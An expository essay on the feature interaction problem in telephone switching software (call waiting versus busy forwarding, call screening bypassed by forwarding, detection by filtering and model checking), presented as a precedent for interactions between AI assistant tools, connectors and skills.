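# The feature interaction problem in telephone software as a precedent for AI plugins

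## Telephone features, AI tools and what it means for them to interact

The feature interaction problem arises in software that people extend piece by piece, when functions that each work correctly alone give wrong or unwanted results together. Telephone engineers named the problem in the 1980s, and their stock example combines two ordinary features. Call waiting sounds a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that the customer can put the first caller on hold and answer. Call forwarding when busy sends a call to another number if the line is in use. When a customer with both features gets a second call during a conversation, the network can forward the call or sound the tone, and either choice means the other feature has not worked. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) point out in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field, that the customer does not get what he or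 she expected in either case.

Neither feature has a bug in the usual sense. A tester who switched on only call waiting and rang a busy line would hear the tone every time, and a tester who switched on only forwarding would see every call go where it should. Giving one feature priority doesn't remove the clash, because doing so effectively disables the other, as Areces, Bouma and de Rijke (1999) observe in *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem*.

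In this literature, a feature is a unit of function added to a basic service, here the ordinary phone call, which engineers call POTS ("plain old telephone service"). *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) distinguishes a basic service from a feature by whether it can stand alone, as a phone call can and call waiting cannot. In her *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, writes the whole system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base, each F is a feature and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. She attributes the difficulty to this operation. Interactions are implicit in the way the features combine, so nobody who reads the features one at a time will see them.

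A feature interaction, then, is one feature changing how another behaves when both are present. Some authors use the term more narrowly. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), whose thesis *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* reviews the earlier work, cites a definition that counts only effects that interfere with a feature's desired operation. He also gives the formula that several research groups share. Let φ1 be a property that the first feature must have and φ2 a property that the second must have. The features interact if

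F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, but F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ φ1 ∧ φ2.

Each feature satisfies its own requirement, but the combination fails to satisfy both at once. For the busy customer, φ1 is "a second call produces a tone" and φ2 is "a second call goes to the other number". Each requirement holds on a line with only its own feature, but on a line with both features, one of the two must fail.

### Switches that ran on programs

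In older exchanges, electrical circuits linked each telephone number to a particular line. This changed when AT&T opened its first electronic central office switch, the No. 1 ESS, in Succasunna, New Jersey, at 12:01 a.m. on May 30, 1965, according to an AT&T retrospective by McSorley and Freeman. A computer ran this exchange from a stored program. In such switches, as Reiff-Marganiec describes them, the computer scans every line at regular intervals for signals, such as a lifted receiver, queues them and hands each one to a call-processing program. The memory also holds a record for each subscriber, meaning the customer for whom a feature is switched on. The record links the number to the line, lists the features the customer has signed up for and marks which are currently active.

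With this design, a telephone company could add a feature by writing code and adding an entry to the record. The designers had wanted this. *No. 1 ESS System Organization and Objectives* (1964), a Bell System paper published the year before the opening, describes the machine as flexible enough for an "ever-changing need for future services". The first of those services included call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling. Call waiting was the most popular of them by 1982, according to another Bell paper, *1A Voice Storage System*.

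All of these features attach to the same basic call, which has a caller's half and a called half. *Intelligent Network (IN)* (1999), from the European standards body ETSI, gives each half its own manager. Braithwaite and Atlee list the stages of each half. On the caller's side, the switch checks that the line may place a call, collects the dialled digits, analyses them, selects a route, checks that it may set up the call and sends the call out. It then waits while the other telephone rings, keeps the connection open while the two people talk, and releases it when one of them hangs up. On the called side, the switch checks that the line may receive the call, hunts for a free line to deliver it on, presents the call, rings the telephone and goes through the same talking and release stages. When a stage fails, the call moves to an exception state.

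Call waiting acts at one point in this sequence. In Braithwaite and Atlee's model, the basic call issues a notice before every change of state, and a feature may consume the notice and substitute a different change. Call waiting acts on the notice that the called side, hunting for a free line, has found the customer busy and is about to move to the exception state. Forwarding when busy by definition depends on the same finding. The two features in the opening example therefore clash because both need an event that the basic call produces only once per incoming call.

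For a while, people settled clashes between features when they wrote them. Reiff-Marganiec explains that at first one company usually made both the base system and most of its features, there weren't many features, and experienced designers who knew the code found the clashes by hand. A Bell Labs abstract, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), gives an example involving automatic callback, which completes a call to a busy number once the line is free. The designers ruled that a caller could not use it if the busy person had call waiting, since that person could still take a second call, unless somebody was already waiting. Writing this rule took someone who understood both features. The abstract calls working out such rules, one existing feature at a time, "a significant task".

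The task grew with the number of features. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, puts telephone switches among the largest software systems in the world, with hundreds of features each. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs and three hundred make 44,850, not counting combinations of three features or calls between customers with different sets of features. Calder and colleagues report that different developers usually added features at different stages of the system's life and tested them in isolation or with one particular service.

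Then governments opened telephone markets to competition, and features from rival vendors had to run side by side. Vendors could not read each other's source code, and Reiff-Marganiec notes that an operator might first encounter a new feature when it was already running. The old switching software beneath these features was also hard to reason about, because it was fragile and its documentation was often out of date. Developers therefore could not test a feature against all the others.

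### How the problem became a research field

Areces and colleagues think the phrase "feature interaction" dates from 1983, when Bellcore, the research company of the regional Bell telephone companies, published a comprehensive set of feature descriptions. Reiff-Marganiec traces the idea of a feature interaction *problem* to a paper T. F. Bowen and colleagues gave at a telecommunications software conference in 1989. If both are right, engineers had the phrase for some years before anyone treated the clashes as one general problem that deserved its own methods.

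Two of Bowen's co-authors, Nancy Griffeth and Yow-Jian Lin, later chaired the first workshop on the subject, in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 1992. The workshop was small. In the preface to *Feature Interactions in Software and Communication Systems X*, Nakamura and Reiff-Marganiec (2009) recall invited talks, short papers and focused discussions, with no formal proceedings. It became a regular series, which Calder and colleagues credit with stimulating much of the research that followed.

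Griffeth and Lin also co-wrote *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, March 1993), a shared set of test cases from Bellcore. The "IN" is the intelligent network, an architecture meant to let competing suppliers bring out new features faster, and the paper names feature interaction as a major obstacle to that goal. It sorts its examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution.

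Later that year Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) surveyed the remedies in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* and divided them into avoidance, detection and resolution. Avoidance means designing features so that the unwanted interaction cannot occur. For example, a company might refuse to sell call waiting and forwarding when busy for the same line. Detection means looking for interactions on the assumption that they will exist, for instance by comparing the two feature descriptions and noticing that both respond to a busy line. Resolution means deciding what the system does about a known interaction. It could offer the second call as a waiting call and forward it only if the customer ignores the tone. Cameron and Velthuijsen found only partial solutions in all three classes.

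Researchers also distinguish off-line methods, which apply while developers are designing the features, from on-line methods, which apply while the features are running. Many on-line methods rely on a feature manager, a component that monitors the running features and controls which may act. Reiff-Marganiec also describes methods in which software agents represent the features and negotiate what happens to the call.

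### Interactions that people want

Much of this vocabulary implies that an interaction is a defect. Zave emphatically objects, arguing that some interactions are helpful but most of the literature assumes they are all bad.

Her main example, which is close to the one at the start, is "busy treatments", features that do something useful when a line is busy, such as forwarding the call, retrying it later or offering voice mail. Each has an action, a condition for using it and a priority, and the system performs only the highest-priority action whose condition holds. If B1 and B2 have conditions E1 and E2, both conditions hold, and B2 ranks higher, the system skips B1, although B1's description calls for it to act. By the formula above, the two features interact, because B1 no longer meets its requirement. Yet the designers intended this outcome, because the priority rule lets them add B2 without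 changing B1. Without the rule, somebody would have to change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and do the same again for each later addition.

So the formula can identify an interaction but can't determine whether it is unwanted. Sometimes even a person who knows both features can't tell. Zave describes Alice, who forwards her calls to Bob, while Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk, then a call for Alice should reach Carol's telephone. If Bob is on vacation, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is Bob's secretary, then it should not, because Alice's calls would go to somebody else's secretary. The features and their settings are the same in both cases, but people switched them on for different reasons, and the network has no record of those reasons.

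Zave therefore adds a task missing from the division into avoidance, detection and resolution. Engineers have to separate good interactions from bad ones, then enable the good ones as well as prevent the bad. Nakamura and Reiff-Marganiec similarly object to the name, saying that "feature interference" would have been a better term for what people wanted to stop.

Feature interaction is also a problem outside telephone software. Reiff-Marganiec cites the editors of the 1992 workshop papers, who held that the problem applies to all large software systems that need constant upgrading.

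### How an AI assistant uses tools

AI assistants have become software of that kind. A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, gives it tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to read a calendar, send an email or run a command.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Priya to Friday. The harness has already put descriptions of the available tools into the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Each description typically gives the tool's name, a brief account of what it does and the inputs it needs. The user's request goes into the same window. The model reads all of this and, instead of answering, writes a call, which consists of the name of the calendar search tool and the inputs "Thursday" and "Priya". The harness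 finds the call in the model's output, runs the tool, perhaps after asking the user for permission, and adds the result to the context window as text. The model then reads the updated window and calls the tool that changes an event. This process repeats until the model writes an answer to the user.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write one turn of the loop as

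o_t → r_t → a_t → o_{t+1},

where o is what the model observes, r its reasoning and a the action it takes, which leads to the next observation. An assistant that works in this way, over many steps, is what the field calls an agent.

When two tools could both serve a request, the model selects one based on their descriptions and everything else in its context window, and it may choose differently the next time. A telephone switch has no equivalent step, because program code decides which feature gets a call that reaches a busy line.

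Most users add tools through connectors. A connector is a packaged link from the assistant to an outside service and contains one or more tools; some platforms call it a plugin, an extension or an app. Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. A developer writes a server, a program that offers tools, and any assistant that supports the standard can list the server's tools and call them. Zhou and colleagues credit MCP with making outside tools easier to reach, but they note that a search tool comes with no guidance on when a search is worth making, and a tool that runs code comes with none on how to check the output. The model must still work out how to combine several tools during the task.

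A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task. Zhou and colleagues define it formally as S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is a set of extra resources such as templates or scripts, and C is the set of conditions under which the assistant should load the skill. In one of their examples, a skill for repairing code has the assistant inspect the failure logs, find the bug, propose a fix, run the tests and revise the fix until it works. Anyone can write a skill, and one public directory lists more than 700,000.

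In Zave's notation, the model and its harness are B, and each tool, connector or skill that the user adds is another F. Many different authors write the Fs, much as they did in the telephone network after competition arrived, and the user who adds them may not know what is in them.

The feature interaction problem might come back with AI tools. Suppose a calendar connector emails the guests whenever an event changes, and the user has also loaded a skill, by a different author, that tells the assistant to write to everyone affected after it moves a meeting. Priya, a guest, gets two messages about the same change. The connector did what its author intended, the assistant followed the skill correctly, and a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. Telephone engineers spent decades on parts that work correctly alone but fail together. The question is how much of what they learned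 still applies when a language model chooses what to do.

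## How correct telephone features fail in combination

Call waiting and forwarding when busy conflict on the same line at the same moment, and an engineer can foresee the conflict by comparing their descriptions. Other interactions are harder to foresee because the features belong to different customers and act at different points in a call. A well-known example combines originating call screening (OCS), which blocks outgoing calls to numbers on the subscriber's list, with call forwarding (CF).

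### How a caller gets past a block

Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe the example with three customers. A has OCS, and C's number is on the list. B forwards all calls to C. Then A calls B.

1. A dials B's number. A's exchange compares it with A's screening list. The list contains C's number and A has dialled B's, so OCS lets the call go ahead and has no further part in it.
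2. The call reaches its called half, where the exchange checks that B's line may receive it. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, model forwarding as a feature that suspends the called half at this stage and starts a second call, from B to C.
3. The second call has a caller's half of its own, which acts for B. B has no screening list, so nothing stops a call from B to C.
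4. C's telephone rings. When C answers, the forwarding feature relays signals between the two calls, and A is talking to C.

Originating call screening (OCS) could compare A's list only with B's number. Call forwarding had C's number but not A's list, so it could not make the comparison either. Both features worked as described. OCS checks the numbers of outgoing calls against a list, and the exchange made that check correctly.

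Whoever set up the list wanted to stop A's telephone from reaching C, but the exchange only stops people from dialling C's number on A's telephone. Before forwarding existed, the two rules had the same effect because a call ended at the number the caller had dialled. Forwarding made their effects differ, although the OCS code had not changed. Kolberg and Magill think most interactions begin this way, when a new service violates an assumption built into the network or an older service.

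Calder and colleagues point out that the network could refuse to forward the call, but then B's feature would fail instead. Either way, the two features interact by the formal definition. Calder and colleagues add that clashes between different customers' features can be very difficult to detect, partly because some features may act inside the network and others outside it.

### Why reversing the order does not help

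Bredereke describes a version of this case within one household. Parents block a number with OCS. Their child programs that number as the forwarding destination for the home line, then dials the home number from the home telephone. OCS compares the home number with the list, finds no match and lets the call through. The call arrives back at the home line, and forwarding sends it on to the blocked number. In Au and Atlee's model, the busy line does not stop this, because forwarding for all calls acts before the exchange looks for a free line.

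Here both features are on the same line, so the failure is harder to attribute to information scattered across the network. An obvious possible cause is the order, with OCS first and forwarding second. If the network worked out the forwarding first and then screened the result, OCS would check the call's final number, and the child's trick would fail.

Bredereke gives an example of how the reversed order fails. A customer who has used OCS to block all long-distance calls is going to visit a friend in a neighbouring town, so he forwards his own calls to the friend's number, which is long-distance. When anyone rings him, the network applies the forwarding, checks the friend's number against the block and refuses the call. Reversing the order lets OCS stop the call it missed before, but also makes it stop calls that it should let through.

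Both orders fail because forwarding has changed what "the called user" means. The number dialled and the telephone that will ring can now differ, and OCS can check only one of them. Bredereke concludes that every service that relies on the idea of a called user has to be redefined in terms of the extended idea. To get both of his cases right, a rule would need to consider where the call began as well as where it will end. The child's call starts at the home telephone and would end at a blocked number, so it should fail. The call to the visitor starts at somebody else's telephone, so his own restriction on outgoing calls shouldn't apply. But the intelligent network, as Bredereke describes it, represents a forwarded call as two ordinary calls joined together, which leaves no natural place for a rule about the whole call.

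The meaning of "the caller" becomes uncertain in the same way. In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and the forwarding feature replaces the original caller's address with Bob's because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Carol has blocked Alice, but when Alice rings Bob, the call reaches Carol because it appears to come from Bob. If Carol misses the call and uses a feature that returns the last call, it rings Bob's number, which forwards the call back to Carol.

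### Voice mail, the "#" key, loops and an announcement

Features other than forwarding can also fail in combination. Zave describes a call-blocking feature that plays the ringing tone to an unwelcome caller without ringing any telephone, so it sounds to the caller as if nobody is at home. If the subscriber also has voice mail, it treats the blocked call as unanswered and picks it up, and the unwelcome caller can leave a message.

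With call blocking, "nobody answered" can mean that the subscriber either missed the call or refused it, and the voice mail feature cannot distinguish the two. Zave gives a similar case in which a sales group's feature picks Bob from the representatives on duty, but his cellphone is off, so his personal voice mail takes the call. The customer would have been better off if the group's feature had tried the next representative.

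Services conflict over the "#" key for the simpler reason that telephones have few keys. Bredereke counts twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones, and designers built many services as if no other service used them. A credit-card calling service asks for a card number and PIN, and afterwards lets the customer press "#" to make another call without entering them again. A voice mail service asks a subscriber calling from someone else's telephone to press "#", then enter a mailbox number and passcode. A traveller who pays by card to check the mailbox therefore has to press a key that both services use.

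The effect of pressing "#" depends on timing. Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, quotes an account of a regular user who knows the mailbox greeting and presses "#" without waiting for it. The card service may still be intercepting keys and treat the press as a request for a second call. The customer can't tell when the interception ends. Bredereke once had a card whose "#" worked only if he held it for at least two seconds, which in effect added a thirteenth button. That fixed the conflict between one pair of services, but there aren't enough such tricks to fix them all.

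The hook switch has even more uses. A brief press on it, called a flash, can get a dial tone, add a new person to the call, swap the current call with one on hold, or drop the last person added. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, explains that the network usually avoids the ambiguity by turning off one feature while another is active, and customers have to learn which. In her own household, somebody would finish with voice mail, press the hook too briefly and dial another number. The exchange treated the press as a flash and put voice mail on hold. When that person hung up after the second call, the telephone rang, and whoever answered heard the voice mail menu.

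Forwarding loops can occur without an ambiguous signal. In another of Zave's examples, a company offers its office workers a mobility service. When Alice signs up, her office number forwards calls to the service, which forwards them to the location listed in her personal data. If that location is her office, the service sends the call back to her office number, which sends it to the service again, and so on. Kolberg and Magill describe the general pattern, in which one feature redirects calls for B to C and another redirects calls for C to B. Each feature forwards correctly, but a feature that handles one step at a time can't recognise the loop.

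Safeguards against loops can cause interactions of their own. Some features query a database during a call, and a switch may limit the number of queries to stop a call from looping forever. Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* describes what happens if the limit is one. A pizza chain advertises a single number, and a feature looks up the caller's area to find the right branch. OCS also needs a query, to fetch the screening list. If a customer has OCS, fetching the list uses up the one query, so the branch lookup fails and the customer can't order a pizza. A limit of two would solve this, but the problem would return if a third feature needed the database.

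In the last of these cases, a call connects two machines, though each was designed to have a person on the other end. Alice is due to join a telephone conference at 2 p.m. and asks the conference server to call her at her personal address. That address has a "Find Me" feature, which searches for her when a call comes in and plays an announcement asking the caller to wait. The server registers the announcement as a person answering and asks for a PIN. The prompt times out, and the server hangs up before Alice can get to a telephone.

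An announcement is a courtesy to a human caller, and a PIN is reasonable to ask of someone who has just picked up the telephone. Both features would have passed tests with human callers and participants. The failure appears only when a call connects one feature to the other instead of to a person.

### How researchers sort the causes

Interactions are common even among a few features. Griffeth examined eight widely used ones, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency service, and found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs, 37 interactions in all. Somebody had already identified these interactions and written rules for them, so the count shows how often designers had to consider a combination, not how often customers ran into trouble.

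Bredereke lists 22 numbered examples in the Bellcore benchmark by Cameron and colleagues, whom he describes as telecom industry practitioners. Au and Atlee count 6 services, 19 features and 23 interactions. The extra interaction may come from the second example, part of which Au and Atlee label "2b".

One of the two ways the benchmark classifies its examples is by how many users and network components are involved. Call waiting and forwarding when busy can interact with only one user and one exchange, whereas the case of A, B and C involves three users who may be on three exchanges. Checking one customer's features will therefore never reveal the interaction between A, B and C.

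The other classification is by cause and has three broad classes, which Bredereke's slides list with their subdivisions. The right-hand column gives cases whose mechanism fits each class.

| Class | Causes within it | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Broken assumptions about features | naming; availability of data; administrative domain; call control; signalling protocol | A reaches C through B's forwarding |
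| Limits of network support | too few signals from the customer's telephone; limited communication between network components | The "#" key; the pizza order |
| Problems of distributed systems | competition for resources; personal copies of a feature; timing and races; features spread over several places; operations that take several steps | Call waiting at both ends of a call |

An example of the first class involves emergency calls. Three-way calling requires a customer to put one person on hold before adding another, but the 911 feature prevents anyone from putting the emergency operator on hold. A customer who wants to connect a friend in distress to the operator must therefore call the friend first and then 911. The designers of three-way calling had assumed that the customer would always control the call.

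In the third class, a feature can interact with another copy of itself. Suppose A and B are talking, and both have call waiting. A puts B on hold to take a call from C. While on hold, B takes a call from D, which puts A on hold too. If A then presses the hook to return to B, A hears nothing. If instead B hangs up on D while A is still talking to C, the description of call waiting supports two different outcomes. B's call waiting treats A as on hold, so B's telephone should ring, but A's call waiting treats B as having left, so A and C can carry on talking.

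Zave describes a feature called "Call ASAP" that waits until two telephones are free, rings its subscriber, and then rings the other person. If any step fails, it tries again shortly afterwards. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other. When both lines become free, the two copies of the feature start at about the same time, interfere with each other, and fail. They retry at about the same time and fail again, though both telephones are idle between attempts.

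Sorting by cause is less helpful when one case has two causes. For example, a customer may press the hook to start a three-way call just as a second call arrives. The telephone has too few signals, so the press might mean "add a person" or "answer the new call". A rule that call waiting takes priority settles what the exchange does, but a customer who hasn't yet heard the call-waiting tone still expects a dial tone and is instead connected to the second caller. Bredereke calls this a mode confusion, in which the system is in one state and its user believes it is in another. He finds 12 of these in 8 of the 22 examples, most often because the user's knowledge of the system is wrong. In these cases, a rule that is clear to the engineers may not make the result any less surprising to the customer.

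There is also a question of how far the benchmark reaches. Shehata et al. (2007) object that it is very specific to telephony, and that its categories are therefore hard to apply to other software. Zave's own list of eight causes depends less on how a telephone works:

- some features are particular exceptions to more general ones;
- the people in a call have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them;
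- several treatments exist for the same condition;
- one feature fills a role and another refers to that role;
- a protocol made for two parties has to serve more;
- designers rely on technology that later changes;
- features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user;
- one signal has more than one meaning.

Several features may each provide a treatment for a busy line, and ranking the treatments by priority can resolve the conflict. Zave also gives an example of changing technology. A call-waiting feature interrupts everything that passes between the customer and the person on hold, which is right when calls consist only of voice. On a videophone, the customer would want only the sound to stop while the picture continued.

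She drew up the list to answer people who expected the problem to vanish with the old telephone network. She says Internet technology eases only one of the eight causes, the overloaded signals. Lennox and Schulzrinne explain in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* that an Internet telephone can state which person it wants to transfer a call to, without an elaborate sequence of hook presses and tones, so the shortage of signals behind the "#" case disappears. But they add that features may sit in devices belonging to competing organisations, which have little reason to cooperate, and that amateurs can write a simple service in a few hours without considering interactions. Bredereke reports a similar result for TINA, an architecture that an international consortium designed from scratch. Checking the benchmark against TINA showed that several interactions, including the forwarding loop,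 could still occur because of violated assumptions or conflicting goals.

### When the same behaviour is right and wrong

Most of these cases have an obvious victim, but Zave's example of Alice, Bob and Carol does not, because the same forwarding chain is right if Bob is Alice's secretary and wrong if Alice has only borrowed his office.

Bob's forwarding has a different meaning in each story. In the first, it means that he is at another telephone, so calls from anyone looking for him, including Alice's callers, should follow him there. In the second, it means that somebody else is standing in for him, which should affect only calls meant for Bob. A telephone number alone can't express the difference. In a case study, Bredereke wrote a specification that treats the telephone, the person and the role the person fills as separate things. It has one kind of forwarding that follows a person, another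 that hands a role to somebody else, and two kinds of blocking. In this specification, the interaction between screening incoming calls and forwarding them disappeared.

This approach requires customers to say which kind of forwarding they mean, and many won't have thought about it. It also didn't remove every conflict, because the two kinds of blocking contradicted each other and Bredereke needed another feature to reconcile them.

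Replacing a caller's address can also be harmful or useful depending on what the users intend. When Bob's forwarding replaced Alice's address with his own, Carol's block stopped working. But Zave's examples of good interactions include a physician who rings patients from home with a feature that replaces his home number with his practice's number. His home number stays private, and patients recognise the caller. If a patient rings back later, the call goes to the practice number, where a Find Me feature locates him, which would not happen if the patient had rung his home.

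Some cases could not be settled even with complete knowledge of what everyone wants, because people want incompatible things. One customer pays to see the numbers of incoming callers, and another pays for an unlisted number to keep it hidden. When the second calls the first, one of them will not get everything they paid for. Bredereke gives an example of a resolution that weakens the display feature, so that it shows only 1-111-1111-1111 for an unlisted caller.

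## Finding interactions before a telephone feature is released

Engineers cannot test every combination of features in a laboratory before release once there are many features, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. A set of n features has n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2^n subsets. Ten features make 45 pairs, which a small team could test, and 1,024 subsets, of which 1,013 contain at least two features. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs and about 1.27 × 10^30 subsets, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion subsets per second.

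Most researchers checked only pairs of features. This misses some failures that need three features, as the failed pizza order would on a switch that allowed two database queries per call. There are also more cases to check than the formula gives. A feature can interact with another copy of itself, which adds n cases. Each pair can also occur in several kinds of call, depending on who has which feature and who calls whom. In the earlier example, OCS and CF fail together when A calls B but not when B calls A.

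### Filtering out the harmless combinations

Analyzing a pair of features closely is slow, so many researchers first run a quick, rough check called filtering. It discards the combinations that are unlikely to interact and passes the rest on for detailed study.

The filter that Kolberg and Magill built is simple enough to follow by hand. It reduces each service to the connection that somebody tried to make, the connection that results, and the customer whose service caused the change:

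- CF: (A, B) → (A, C), triggered by B
- OCS: (A, B) → (A, treatment), triggered by A

The program rearranges the parties in one of the two services in every possible way. One variant of originating call screening (OCS) is (A, C) → (A, treatment), in which A tries to call C and hears a "treatment", meaning a recorded announcement or a tone. This variant blocks (A, C), the connection that call forwarding (CF) produces. One of the program's six rules flags this pattern, in which one service diverts a call to a connection that another service blocks. Another rule flags two services that the same customer triggers on the same connection, such as call waiting and forwarding when busy. A third flags loops, where each service produces the connection that the other starts from. The remaining rules cover services that ring a caller back.

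Kolberg and Magill tried the program on twelve common services, which make 66 pairs and produced 1,026 call configurations. The program flagged 95 of these, a little over 9 per cent, in no noticeable time. Kolberg and Magill examined the discarded configurations and found no interactions among them. This matters more than the number of false alarms, because a false alarm takes an engineer some time at the next stage, whereas nobody rechecks a configuration the program has discarded.

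The program saves work by narrowing each pair of services to the one or two kinds of call an engineer should look at. It flags all 45 pairs among ten of the twelve services, because those ten all act on an ordinary call from A to B and have B as the customer who triggers them. This fits with Griffeth's count, in which most pairs of common features had specified interactions. A filter can't safely discard many pairs when most of them interact somehow.

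The test also favored the method, since Kolberg and Magill chose the services and wrote the rules themselves. They concede that three of the six rules could be seen as aimed at two particular services in the set. Their notation leaves out time and cannot yet describe a three-person call. But it needs so little information that someone who knows only what a rival's service does for its customers could write the equation for it.

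Two published processes gave interactions a stage of their own in a telephone company's work. Bellcore's process, as Calder and colleagues describe it, covers the writing of descriptions and specifications in detail, and then analyses interactions with a proprietary method and proprietary tools. The other came from P509, a project that ran from 1995 to 1997 under EURESCOM, a research body of the European telephone operators, with Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia among the partners. P509 set out four steps:

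1. Preparation: update the service descriptions and decide which services to analyse this time.
2. Filtering: pick out the combinations that look likely to interact.
3. Detection: analyse those combinations in detail.
4. Solving: find a remedy for each problem.

P509 separated this work from the creation of services and assigned it to two new business roles, one for services within a single company and one for services from different companies. A company adopting the process would therefore have had to reorganise as well as buy tools. Calder and colleagues found no experimental results in the papers on either process, so there is no published measure of how many interactions the processes caught.

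### The formal test

Detection needs an exact question. The formula given earlier supplies one, and du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*, writes it with the basic network N included. Two features interact if

N ⊕ F1 ⊨ φ1 and N ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ2, but N ⊕ F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ φ1 ∧ φ2.

For OCS and CF, the two properties could be:

- φ1 (OCS): if A starts a call and ends up talking to x, then x is not on A's screening list.
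- φ2 (CF): if anybody calls B while B is forwarding to C, the call goes to C.

In a network with OCS but no forwarding, every call ends at the number dialled, and OCS refuses the numbers on A's list, so A never talks to anyone on it and φ1 holds. In a network with CF but no screening, nothing can stop a call from being forwarded from B to C, so φ2 holds. If a network has both features, C is on A's list, and A calls B, then φ2 requires the call to go to C. When C answers, A is talking to somebody on the list, so φ1 fails. If the network refuses the forwarded call instead, φ1 holds but φ2 fails.

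The result depends on how the engineer words the properties. Suppose the engineer had written φ1 as "if A dials a number on the list, the network refuses the call". This accurately describes what the OCS code does and holds with or without forwarding, so the test would report no interaction. To find the problem, the engineer has to write down what the customer wanted from the list, which the code doesn't record.

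A model checker is a program that answers such questions by exhaustively searching a model of the network. A state is a complete record of the model at one moment: which receivers are off the hook, which calls exist and what stage each feature has reached. The program starts with every telephone idle, applies every event that could come next, such as A or B lifting the receiver, and checks the properties in each new state that results. It repeats this from every new state until no event leads to another new one. If a property fails, the program prints the events that led to the failure, in this case that A dialled B, C's telephone rang and C answered. If the search finishes without a failure, the properties hold in the model for every possible sequence of events.

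### Signs of trouble that need no written property

Engineers can also look for behaviour that is suspicious regardless of what the features are meant to do. Calder and colleagues list many such signs. In a deadlock, each feature waits for the other and the call cannot proceed. In nondeterminism, one event in one state has two possible outcomes and nothing decides between them, as when a second call reaches a busy line that has both call waiting and forwarding when busy. In an inconsistent state, two parts of the model contradict each other, as in the earlier case of call waiting at both ends of a call. Calder and colleagues think this approach may be better for finding unpredicted interactions, because engineers do not have to guess in advance which property will break.

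An engineer can use Braithwaite and Atlee's state-machine method to look for interactions before a feature is released. The engineer writes each feature as a table, and each row gives a state, an incoming signal, the signals the feature sends out and the next state. The tables sit in a stack on top of the basic call. The highest feature receives each signal first and may pass it on, change it or absorb it. To add a feature, the engineer writes only that feature's table. A program then combines the tables and checks every reachable state for interactions. In 1997 Au and Atlee applied the method to the 23 interactions in the Bellcore benchmark.

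| Type of interaction | How the program recognises it | Example | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control modification | One feature absorbs a signal, or refuses a change of state, that another needs | Call waiting prevents the busy signal that automatic callback relies on | 6 |
| Data modification | A signal arrives with a mark showing that a feature has altered it | One feature hides the caller's number and another displays it | 1 |
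| Resource contention | Features request more of a resource than the line has | Call waiting and three-way calling both need the line's only bridge, the equipment for joining a second call | 1 |
| Reachability | States that occur without the added feature never occur in combination | Two customers forward to each other | 3 |
| Assertion violation | Statements that features make about a call cannot all be true | OCS and CF | 4 |

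The program could detect the first four types, which account for 11 of the 23 interactions. Au and Atlee were still programming the check for assertion violations, which they expected to raise the total to 15. That check resembles the formal test. OCS includes the assertion that it has screened the number of anyone A is connected to. CF then connects A to C, whose number has not been screened, so the assertions contradict each other.

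Seven of the eight remaining interactions involved services or features that the notation could not describe, such as hotel billing and credit-card calling. When a credit-card customer presses "#" for another call, the feature has to send the basic call from conversation back to collecting digits, and the basic call has no such step. The eighth was a race between two features that ring each other's customers at the same moment. Au and Atlee write that they were "pleasantly surprised" by the result, because they had designed the method only for features inside a switch. They had described all 15 such features among the benchmark's 19.

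### Why the search gets difficult

The title of a 1993 paper by Gaarder and Audestad, listed in the FORCES Project's *Telecommunications Service Bibliography*, refers to "the undecidability of a general feature interaction problem". If the problem is undecidable, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether features interact. Researchers avoid this by building models with a finite number of states. A search of such a model must end, but it may take too long to be practical.

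Combining features can make the model much larger, a problem known as state explosion. Au and Atlee give an example with two customers, B and C, in conversation. The combined model has about 200 transitions (steps from one state to another) when B's three-way calling is the only feature, and about 1,000 when C's call waiting is the only feature. With both, it has more than 5,000, because B may start a three-way call at any point in C's use of call waiting and the program has to consider every ordering. Features that affect each other least produce the largest models, since neither restricts when the other can act, so a search may take longest on the pairs with the fewest interactions to find.

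Du Bousquet's team met the limit early, when they modelled four customers using a model checker called Lesar on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. Even the simplest pairs, made of features whose diagrams had two or three states each, took more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions to explore. The diagram for call forwarding had 16 states. Lesar ran out of memory or time on four of the twelve pairs, and all four included some form of forwarding. Cutting the model to three customers did not help. A modern computer would get further, but each additional yes-or-no fact in a model can double the number of states, so doubling the memory may allow only one more such fact.

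Researchers have found ways to shrink the search. If A calling B differs from B calling A only in the names, the program can explore just one of them. It can also skip some orderings of events that do not affect each other. Calder and colleagues call such techniques "very promising", but in their review only a few approaches searched exhaustively, and the rest examined selected or incomplete behaviour.

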